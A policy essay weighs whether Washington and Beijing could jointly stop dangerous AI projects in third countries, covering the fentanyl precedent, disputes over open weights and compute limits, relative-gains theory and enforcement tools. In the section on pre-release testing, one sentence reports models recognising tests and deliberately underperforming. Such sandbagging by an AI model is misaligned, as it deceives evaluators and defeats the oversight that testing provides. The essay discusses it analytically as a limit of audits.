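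The timing of China's actions, which a shortage of inspectors alone would not explain, suggests that willingness mattered a great deal. China promised the 2019 ban during a trade truce, stopped cooperating after the visit to Taiwan, warned its companies within days of the 2023 summit, and timed its export lists around the meetings of 2025 and 2026.

But this pattern is clearest for public measures, which a ministry can time as it likes, and policing may not have followed it. If Chinese police helped cause the shortage of mid-2023, they did some of their most useful work while cooperation was officially suspended. American officials who judged China only by its diplomacy would have missed it.

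### What the tariffs bought

The tariffs probably made fentanyl a higher priority in Beijing, but their effect on China's later measures is hard to establish. Most of the fall in fentanyl deaths came in 2024, before the tariffs existed. China's new controls of July 2025 are weak evidence of an effect, because China had said in a March white paper that work on them was already under way. The strongest evidence is the permits for 13 chemicals, which China announced in the month after the Busan meeting. China added five more chemicals after the Supreme Court had struck down the tariff, though the threat of other tariffs may have contributed, since the two countries still had a trade truce to protect.

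Washington cut the tariff before anyone could tell whether the new permits would reduce sales. Liu warns that tariffs can encourage Beijing to offer visible rules without making local officials enforce them. This often happens when effort is hard to observe and the reward depends on something easy to see, such as a longer list of chemicals. The partner then has a reason to lengthen the list but little reason to enforce it. The permits also apply only to exports to three countries, so a dishonest seller could ship the same chemicals to a fourth and have someone forward them to Mexico.

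Liu would judge the controls by whether China refuses export licences, seizes shipments, prosecutes sellers, closes companies and blocks payments, and by whether the same people reappear under new names. Chinese officials have given few figures on any of this. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close counter-narcotics communication, cooperation* (2026), the head of the police narcotics bureau mentions several nationwide campaigns and "a number of cases" based on American leads, without saying how many.

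Some signs suggest that cooperation may outlast a single summit. China's police ministry and the FBI set up a working group on drugs in January 2026. CCTV News's *禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026) ("Anti-drug cooperation enters the summit consensus, and China and the US can do more") says the two agencies now have four working groups, which also cover online fraud, violent crimes against children, and fugitives. It reports three joint drug cases made public so far in 2026 and one anti-fraud operation with a third country's police. That operation is a small example of joint enforcement abroad, although the target was a criminal gang that no government wanted to defend.

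Pressure can also discourage cooperation. China's white paper opposes "unreasonable pressure" over fentanyl, and its foreign minister accused Washington of answering goodwill with tariffs. If China had been working hard in ways the Americans couldn't see, the tariff punished it despite that work. A partner treated that way may decide that such work isn't worth doing.

### How AI differs

An AI freeze would be easier to police than the fentanyl trade in one respect. Fentanyl precursors come from a huge chemical industry with many small sellers and plenty of substitutes, while a large AI training run needs thousands of chips from a few factories. A Chinese official could honestly say he had never heard of a ten-person chemical trader in Hebei, but would find it much harder to say that about a data centre the size of a shopping mall that Chinese engineers had helped to build. If such a site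 stayed open after a warning, the United States would have good reason to suspect that China was unwilling to close it. Ignorance would be a more believable excuse for a small cluster of chips.

But the results of a freeze would be harder to judge. Americans can count fentanyl deaths every month, test the drug's purity and compare the United States with Canada, yet researchers still disagree about what China contributed. A freeze would have no similar count, and a few years without a dangerous model would be only weak evidence of China's effort.

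The harm from fentanyl also falls mostly on one partner. China says in its white paper that the drug has done only limited damage there, so Beijing can treat its help as a favour to Washington and withdraw it when relations worsen. But a gang with a stolen AI model could attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones, and China would want to stop it even when relations were bad. A military AI project in a country friendly to Beijing would be more like fentanyl, because most of the danger would fall on Americans and their allies. China could suspend its help the next time a senior American politician visited Taiwan.

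## Would Washington and Beijing agree on which AI projects are dangerous?

When the United States and China argue about fentanyl, they at least start from a shared United Nations list of dangerous chemicals. There is no such list of AI projects, and the two governments could disagree about what makes a project dangerous, whether its owner counts as a third party, and how soon anyone needs to act.

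A project might be dangerous because of what its model can do, what the owner wants it for, who the owner is, or how few precautions the owner takes. If a Japanese laboratory and a Russian one had equally capable models, a government that worries mainly about capability would treat them alike, but one that worries mainly about owners would not.

### What American officials fear

American officials say they fear misuse by criminals and terrorists. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported officials' alarm that such groups might use Claude Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. This alarm was the background to the protocol against "non-state bad actors" that Bessent announced in May.

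But Bessent told an audience in New York in June that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", ranking it above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He is only one official, but he leads the AI talks with China, and Trump has often said that the country that leads in AI "wins".

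In November, Bessent responded to the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks by calling for American labs to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. That would do little to stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model, so he seems to have been thinking about the rivalry at least as much as the attacks. The US government has also acted against Chinese models as a group. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the State Department told American embassies to publicise the models' dangers and that the Defense Department bans them from its systems. He suspects that part of the motive may be to protect American companies from competition.

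### What Chinese officials fear

The most detailed Chinese statement is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, ten days before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington. TC260 is a committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework isn't law, but Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

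TC260 calls innovation the first priority, but it also wants prompt action against risks to national security and human survival. It hopes countries can agree on rules for catastrophic risks. American officials would recognize much of this. For example, TC260 warns that someone with little technical skill can now launch a complex cyberattack by describing it in ordinary language.

Washington would dislike other parts. TC260's list of AI risks includes "certain countries" using export controls to cut off the world's supply of chips and software. Those controls are the main American tool for keeping advanced AI out of dangerous hands. The United States has not wanted to discuss them in this setting, and its September proposal for an incident alert system left out chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

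Domestic politics also shapes what Beijing considers dangerous. Sheehan and Singer find in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that the wish to control politically sensitive content has mainly driven China's binding AI rules. Beijing might see a foreign model that answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings as a threat to stability, while Washington would see the answers as free speech.

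China also presents itself as the champion of countries with little AI. An official researcher quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework focuses on") stresses helping poorer countries develop their own AI. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University, in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), describes China's AI cooperation abroad as mostly open-source models, infrastructure and training for the Global South. Beijing would therefore find it awkward to tell a developing country that its data centre was too big.

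The two governments might accept the same definition of a dangerous project and still disagree over who should write it. Beijing objects to exclusive groupings, and TC260 wants global rules to come from open bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization. In May, by contrast, Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its approach and "roll those out to the world". ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China has accused the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

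Neither government sees slowing AI down as urgent, partly because each distrusts the other. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and cooperation with China, but also for keeping the American chip controls. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the Trump administration had flatly rejected such calls from the industry because of the race with China.

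### Seven possible targets

Neither government has published a list of foreign projects it would want to stop, so the judgments in this table are inferences from their statements, alliances and past behaviour, assuming that both already take the danger of advanced AI seriously.

| Project | Washington's probable view | Beijing's probable view |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals adapting an open-weight model | Dangerous | Dangerous |
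| An American-built cluster of chips in the Gulf | Safe while American companies run it | Suspicious |
| A European company releasing strong weights | Tolerable for now | Tolerable for now, and perhaps useful |
| A Russian military program | Dangerous | Russia's own business, unless it threatens China |
| A frontier project in Japan or Taiwan | Acceptable, perhaps welcome | Dangerous |
| A private lab in the United States | A domestic matter | Dangerous |
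| A private lab in China | Dangerous | A domestic matter |

The evidence that Washington and Beijing would agree is strongest for AI projects run by criminals. Besides the American statements, the 2025 version of China's framework warned that open models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", as Sheehan and Singer report. It also warned that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems. Criminals and terrorists usually have no government to protect them, so neither power would have to act against a friendly country.

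The rows on Russia and on Japan and Taiwan show nearly opposite concerns. If a Russian and a Japanese laboratory trained identical models, Washington would probably worry about the Russian one and Beijing about the Japanese one. Because the models would have the same capabilities, the difference must depend mostly on who owns them. Considering each system's purpose might bring the two governments slightly closer. Trump and Xi agreed in November that no major military operation should start without a human, and they could both object to a Russian system that broke this rule. But they made the promise for their own forces, and Beijing would still have to confront a partner over the violation.

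Taiwan raises the separate problem of who counts as a third party. Beijing claims the island, so it would probably say that a Taiwanese lab was a firm inside China and that only China could regulate it. Washington could hardly accept this, because it would give Beijing a claim to inspect or close companies on an island it does not control. But an agreement that left Taiwan out would not cover the factories that make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

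In the Gulf, Beijing would probably complain more about American control of the chips than about an Arab state having them, a position more consistent with its support for wider access. Washington might answer that American control makes the site safe. An inspector's report on what the chips were doing might not settle the argument, because each government would also care about what the owner could do with them next year.

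Each government also seems to fear the other's private labs more than it fears most third parties. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would let the United States monitor them. He also describes a fear in Washington that Chinese users could use advanced American models to attack American infrastructure. Joint enforcement would not cover these labs, but it would be hard to persuade either government to stop a middling project in a distant country while the other's strongest companies carried on. The two would probably have to agree to restrain their own labs first.

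### The dispute over open-weight models

Washington and Beijing could agree to arrest the criminals in the table but disagree about the company that released the model they used. If it was a Chinese open-weight model, Washington might want the company to stop releasing such models, and Beijing could refuse.

TC260 describes weaknesses in both open and closed models. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and the developer can't repair every copy after a flaw is found. With a closed model, the company alone designs the safeguards, and outsiders have trouble checking them. Both points are true, and the comparison also suits China, because most leading American models are closed and most Chinese ones are open. But the weakness of open models is more serious for stopping misuse by third parties, because a company can cut off a criminal who uses its closed model but can't take back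 a download.

China may be getting more cautious about releasing open models. The new framework forbids some ways of downloading and using them, according to an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI safety governance gets another upgrade"). In July MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, partly because its leaders feared the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. How far this has gone is unclear. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) covered a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in early September, but at the end of the month it ran an article headed "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?"

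The American position on open models is mixed. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models of its own to counter China's, ABC News reported. An analyst cited by MacCarthy says Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Washington therefore has a commercial reason as well as a security reason to dislike Chinese open models. Beijing would notice the inconsistency if Washington demanded limits on open weights while promoting American open models.

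A rule that covered only the strongest models would be more realistic. Both governments could withhold the weights of models that would seriously help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave other models unrestricted. MacCarthy says the United States already uses export controls to decide which American models companies may release to the public. Bessent told Axios that the September talks would cover both open and closed models.

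The harder case would be a company such as Mistral in France, which released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model in October 2026. Neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to object today, since companies in both countries release open models too. Under a freeze, they would have to tell a French company not to release the weights of its next model, even if France had no part in writing the rule. In that case, China would be enforcing the kind of exclusive arrangement it says it opposes.

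### Could a technical limit settle it?

The two governments could try to avoid arguing about owners and motives by agreeing on a measurable trigger. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A Japanese run over that limit would break the rule just as a Russian one would, and nobody would have to prove what either owner intended.

Similarly, the first version of China's AI safety governance framework suggested that some future rules should apply only to systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reached a set level, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). The 2026 version grades risk by a system's use, its level of intelligence and how widely people use it. By that method, a small model that runs a power grid could rank above a much larger one that writes advertisements. This may be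 a sensible way to regulate products at home, but it gives rivals far more to argue about than a count of operations does.

A limit on compute would also miss the case on which the two governments most clearly agree, which is a criminal group using AI for hacking. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take a company about 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the draft's limit. But if the company releases the weights, a gang could train the model on another billion tokens about hacking with only about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one-fortieth of the level at which the draft would require approval. Sixteen H100 chips, the number the draft lets anyone keep without monitoring, could probably do this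 in less than a day.

So the limit would work on the original developer but not on the gang. Because it ignores who owns a project, it would catch a careful allied lab along with a reckless one, and each government would be tempted to ask for an exception as soon as the rule caught an ally. The limit would need regular revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, and every revision would reopen the question of whose projects it should catch.

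Testing what the finished model can do measures the danger more directly. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral standards body set tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that approved auditors check models before release. The United States could require cloud companies and websites that distribute open models to refuse any model that had not passed. The subjects of the tests should not be very controversial. In the China Daily article, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, named almost the same three dangers as risks the two countries share.

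Tests before release would still miss military models that nobody planned to release and models that gangs never submitted to an auditor. By the time auditors found a problem, the dangerous model would already exist and someone could steal it. TC260 also reports that some models have recognised that they were being tested and deliberately done worse, so a model that passed might still be dangerous.

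The two governments would also have to agree on how much danger is too much. The alert system they agreed on in September shows how easily that decision could become political. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the system as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security, and Beijing could say that about almost any advanced project in Taiwan. A score on an agreed hacking test would be much more precise, but someone would still have to set the limit.

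The United States and China could also agree that a model had failed a test and still disagree about what should happen to it. Claude Mythos would presumably have failed a strict hacking test, but the ability that made it dangerous also made it useful for repairing software. If a Japanese or Emirati company built a similar model, the two governments could disagree about whether the company should delete it, lock it away, or share it, and with whom.

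## Why would the country that is behind help enforce a freeze?

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on which projects were dangerous, a freeze would keep China behind the United States, because American companies have the best AI models and far more computing power. China would then have to spend years holding other countries back to preserve a ranking with its rival at the top. It might refuse even if the freeze made it much safer, because the United States would gain more.

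### The argument about relative gains

Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. The best-known version of the argument is in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988). No world government protects states from one another, so each has to worry that a partner who gains more today will use the extra strength against it later. Grieco therefore expected states to turn down even very beneficial agreements if their partners would gain more.

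He also gave a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discusses. A state values an agreement at its own gain minus k times its partner's advantage:

value = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

The number k measures how much a state minds falling behind. Suppose a freeze gives the leader 6 and the follower 2, while no freeze gives each of them 1. The freeze is then worth 2 − 4k to the follower, which is its own gain minus k times the gap between the two states. No freeze is worth 1, so the follower accepts only if k is at most 0.25. If k were 0.5, the follower would reject the freeze even though it would double the follower's own gain.

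If the leader transfers 1.5 to the follower, the gains become 4.5 and 3.5. The freeze is then worth 3.5 − k to the follower, which accepts it for k up to 2.5. Transferring a quarter of the leader's gain raises the limit on k tenfold, because each unit transferred narrows the gap by two.

Nobody knows China's k, its sensitivity to relative gains, but *Partners and rivals* (Tucker 1991) lists five conditions that Grieco said raise a state's k. It is higher when the partner is a long-term adversary, the issue is security, the state's relative power is declining, gains in a field are easy to turn into new capabilities there, and those capabilities are useful in other fields. Four of these conditions clearly fit AI. The exception is declining power, since China has been growing stronger for decades.

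Two replies to Grieco appeared in 1991. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters much less when there are more competitors. With many rivals, a state that refuses a good deal because one partner would gain more may fall behind all the others. This offers little reassurance for now, because the race to build the most advanced AI is close to a contest between two countries.

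Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern for relative gains to their situation, whereas Grieco had treated it as a fixed preference. A gap matters most when the state that is ahead could later use it to coerce the other. If fighting would do too much damage to be worthwhile, the two states can live with unequal gains. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, draws the lesson that a state's concern for relative gains is an outcome to explain and depends on how threatened the state is. For example, China's nuclear weapons might keep this concern (Grieco's k) fairly low, unless Beijing came to believe that American AI could find its missile submarines.

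In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the problem, and he thought Powell had left out other reasons to fear a partner's gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that did not need those assumptions. Powell's point is probably the most useful for a freeze, because it suggests that the leader could win over the follower by making its lead harder to use as a threat.

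### How far behind is China?

China is only a few months behind the United States in the quality of its published models. The best open-weight model is Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough guide. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better Chinese release. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

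Some comparisons show an even smaller gap. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at the time (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The gap had been 12 points before, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?").

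All these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The gap may also grow soon. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the future gap at up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Raschka's measure would reach nine months if China released nothing better before June.

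China is much further behind in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, run by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 in early 2028. Comparing single sites can mislead, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but China does no better in chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's chips provide roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

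Individual Chinese chips are also worse, and the gap is growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times in 2026 to nine times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of fast memory that year, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### Why the two gaps point in different directions

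A follower must compare the freeze with what would happen without one. Lieshout criticises Grieco for leaving out this comparison, since a state may accept the smaller share of an agreement if the alternative is worse. The table uses the freeze from the earlier example and varies only the alternative. The last two columns give the highest k at which the follower would accept the freeze.

| What the follower expects without a freeze | Leader's and follower's gains without a freeze | Highest k if the freeze gives 6 and 2 | Highest k after a transfer of 1.5 |
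|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side pulls ahead | 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| The follower overtakes the leader | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The leader pulls away | 3 and 0 | 2 | No limit |
| Third parties catch up with both | −2 and −2 | 1 | 5.5 |

If Chinese models were only three months behind American ones, Chinese leaders might think they were about to overtake the United States and that a freeze would take away their chance. They might also think their shortage of computing power matters less than Americans believe, because Chinese engineers have learned to do more with fewer chips.

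The United States' lead in chips suggests that it will pull further ahead in AI. If better models keep requiring more computing power, China will find it harder to keep up each year. On this view, China would benefit from a freeze now, while it is still close, because it would otherwise lose the race.

But the gap in chips also makes a freeze more dangerous for China. Countries could still run old models under a limit on training new ones, and a country with many more chips could run many more copies to look for weaknesses in foreign networks or design weapons. If the freeze collapsed, the United States could start a huge training run at once, while China was still looking for chips. Powell would expect advantages like these to worry a state, because the leader could use them to coerce it. Beijing could therefore want a freeze on models but reject one that left every American data centre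 running.

### Would China talk only because it is behind?

Bessent has repeatedly said that America's lead makes talks possible. In May, Lawder reported Bessent's view that there would be no discussions with China on AI if China were leading. In June, Bessent said the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to Seth.

He could be right, since a government that expects to fall further behind has a good reason to negotiate limits early. But China was also behind during the roughly two years without official talks, so the American lead alone cannot explain why talks resumed in 2026. In May, China's foreign ministry gave a different reason, saying that the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together, which makes the two countries sound like equals.

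Bessent's claim would also be a poor basis for a freeze. If China is negotiating because the United States is ahead, Washington has a reason to protect its lead and no reason to compensate China for it. Chinese officials who heard this claim would reasonably conclude that the United States wanted a freeze to make its lead permanent.

So far their public complaints have been about export controls and an American "monopoly", because neither government has proposed a freeze for them to respond to. The closest thing to a proposal was Amodei's September essay. For a country that is behind, slower development with the chip controls still in place is almost the worst combination. 佘 mocked American companies in general for making a show of demanding brakes on advanced AI while releasing one flagship model after another.

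### What could compensate the follower?

In 1922 Japan agreed to stay behind the United States and Britain in battleships, accepting a limit of three fifths of their levels. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new naval bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made it harder for them to use their larger fleets near Japan. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's telegrams, so American negotiators knew how low a limit Japan would accept. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the arrangement ended two years later.

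For AI, chips are the most obvious incentive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries whose AI rules pass international checks should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. An international agency would both share the benefits of AI and check compliance. China needs the chips, and the United States could deliver them year by year and stop if China neglected enforcement.

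But chips would also make China stronger in the next negotiation. Fearon (1997) analyses this kind of problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, using the example of territory, since land that a state wins can later strengthen its army. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns that three million H200 chips sold to China in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could make itself until at least 2028. It expects such sales to help Chinese companies close the gap with American models.

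The United States does sell some chips to China. Lawder reported in May that it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. But a few licences for individual companies are much easier to defend than a permanent duty to supply a rival. Washington could try to limit the danger by keeping the chips in data centres monitored by inspectors and allowing only finished models to run there. Beijing might object that it had been promised compensation but had become an American client instead.

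Money, cheaper medicines or access to finished models would be easier for the United States to give. Governments sometimes pay for agreements directly. From 2010, the United States paid Brazil $147 million a year not to retaliate against continued American cotton subsidies. Washington would find a payment more attractive if China couldn't easily turn it into power, but such a payment would do little to reassure Beijing for the same reason. It could compensate China for lost business but would leave it just as exposed to American coercion.

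The United States could give China an equal vote without giving up any chips. On the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose, China could block any later change that favoured American companies. This veto would help China most when the limits needed revising, but it would not affect the chips American companies already had. Washington might refuse because China could also use the veto to protect a client state. Bessent wants to spread American values through the rules, which is far from offering China an equal vote.

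The two countries could also set limits that bind the leader first. If they capped models at the level of the best Chinese one, American companies would have to stop while Chinese companies caught up, which might take only a few months. But China could not be sure that American companies had stopped using stronger models they had never released. A cap on computing power would be easier to check but much harder for Americans to accept. The owner of Colossus 2 would have to switch off about 93% of it to match the Huawei site.

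American leaders may even think China should compensate them for agreeing to a freeze. Tucker studied joint projects between a stronger and a weaker partner and concluded that the weaker one has to compensate the stronger for the loss of its lead. His evidence came from two Franco-German military aircraft projects, so his conclusion may not apply well to a freeze, which stops both partners and shares no technology. But his reasoning would appeal to an American president who expected to win the race.

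The earlier example shows how this could block a deal. If the leader expects to pull away and has the same k as the follower, no freeze is worth 3 + 3k to it, while a freeze with the transfer of 1.5 is worth 4.5 + k. The leader will refuse to pay that much if k is above 0.75, though it might accept a smaller transfer. If Washington expects to pull away while Beijing expects to overtake, each will think the other should pay.

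### What both lose if others catch up

The United States and China would both lose their special position if other countries built equally powerful AI. In the table, the follower accepts an uncompensated freeze up to k = 1 if it expects third parties to catch up, but only up to k = 0.25 if it expects things to stay as they are. Lieshout similarly argues that a state may hate that its ally gains more from an alliance, yet still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it.

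China may have to worry about this sooner than the United States does, because a country that is catching up would normally reach China's level first. As more countries approached, the contest would also become more like the one Snidal described, in which the gap between any two countries matters less. But successful enforcement would stop those countries from catching up, so the United States and China would still compare themselves mainly with each other. China could still resent being second, even after benefiting from joint enforcement for years.

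China's willingness to help would also depend on whose project was catching up. Several of the most likely candidates are in France, Japan and the Gulf, which are friendly to the United States. Stopping them would do China little harm and would deprive Washington of capable allies, so strict enforcement there could be part of China's compensation. China would gain much less from stopping a Russian project, which would probably threaten the United States more.

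## Would the tools of enforcement threaten the partner?

To stop AI projects in other countries, the United States and China would have to get better at finding data centres and shutting them down. That would also make each better at finding and shutting down the other's data centres. So Beijing might sincerely want a foreign project stopped but not want Washington to have the means to stop it.

### The security dilemma

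This is a case of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defence. If a dollar spent on attack achieves more than a dollar spent on defence, or if whoever strikes first usually wins, a frightened state has to arm heavily and act fast. It is also worse when states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade, so a neighbour that builds them is less alarming than one that buys tanks. The table shows how the two conditions combine.

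| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | States still alarm each other, but all of them can be fairly safe |
| States can tell them apart | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can arm differently and get some warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming others |

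Leaders' beliefs about whether weapons favor attack matter as much as the weapons themselves. Jervis thought Europe before the First World War came close to the most dangerous case, because its leaders were sure that attack had a big advantage, when in fact trenches and machine guns favored defense.

Enforcement is hard to make purely defensive. A country can protect its own computers without threatening anybody, but it can't close a foreign data centre that way. Jervis noted that even a peaceful state may want offensive weapons if it has promised to attack anyone who makes war on a third country. A promise to stop other people's AI projects creates a similar need.

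### Five tools

Satellites and informants that can find a secret data centre in Central Asia can also find one in Inner Mongolia or Texas. A map of a site's power lines and cooling equipment helps an inspector estimate its computing power, but it would also help a bomber choose a target. Neither country can tell which use the other intends. But the two already spy on each other, and watching a site does not damage it, so better intelligence on third parties would probably add only a little to the threat.

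Remote disabling is more worrying. If an American company could switch off a smuggled chip in a third country, it could presumably switch off the same kind of chip in Shanghai, and the US government could order it to. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chips it sold to China. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese engineers can examine a chip, but proving that billions of transistors contain no hidden switch is extremely hard. China could avoid the risk by using only Huawei's chips, but it would then have much less computing power.

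Cyber operations probably come closest to Jervis's most dangerous case. A flaw in widely used software exists in the partner's systems as well as the target's. If the United States keeps the flaw secret so that it can attack a criminal gang's servers, Chinese hospitals stay exposed. If it reports the flaw, everyone can repair it, including the gang. For the same reason, neither government can show its partner a cyber weapon to prove that it is only for third parties.

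Attackers also seem to have the advantage for now. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell cyber defences, so they had a commercial reason to raise the alarm. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws. But Beijing is worried too. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen was alarmed by what the models could do, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

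Supply chain controls also work against the partner, and the United States already uses them against China. China can do the same with minerals. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips and much else, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in Busan. Such controls are fairly easy to interpret, because governments usually publish their export rules and the effects take months. The dispute is over why a government imposes them. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post asking for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that many observers took the post as a statement of Chinese conditions.

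Military strikes would do the most damage, but preparing for them might add less to the threat the two countries already pose to each other than a new cyber weapon would. Both already have nuclear weapons and missiles that can reach the other's data centres. Jervis argued that nuclear retaliation works much like a strong defence, since attacking makes no sense if the victim can destroy the attacker. New bases near the partner's borders would still alarm it. Joint air strikes, which a Pentagon paper proposed in 1963, would also alarm it, because each air force would learn how the other finds its targets and gets past air defences.

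### The cryptography disclosure

The ability to find weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet is an example of a capability that no rival can ignore. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which aim to resist attacks by quantum computers.

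Earlier findings had been less serious. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

American agencies had first mentioned the new discoveries on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from that day. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the warning the next day in *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026) ("US government calls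 for encryption upgrades to guard against AI"). So Beijing knew that the Americans had found something, but presumably did not know what it was.

A way to break common encryption would be very useful for enforcement, because American investigators could read the messages of a company secretly training a forbidden model. They might also be able to read the messages of Chinese banks and ministries. China has its own encryption standards, but it is unclear from the companies' statement whether the flaws affect those standards.

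There is no public evidence that the US government has used the flaws to spy on anyone, and if it only wanted to exploit them, it would have done better to keep them secret. The public warning also helps Chinese organisations protect themselves. But Anthropic and OpenAI have not published exact discovery dates, so Chinese officials can't know how much of a head start the US government had. Officials who trust the current US government might also worry about what a later one would do.

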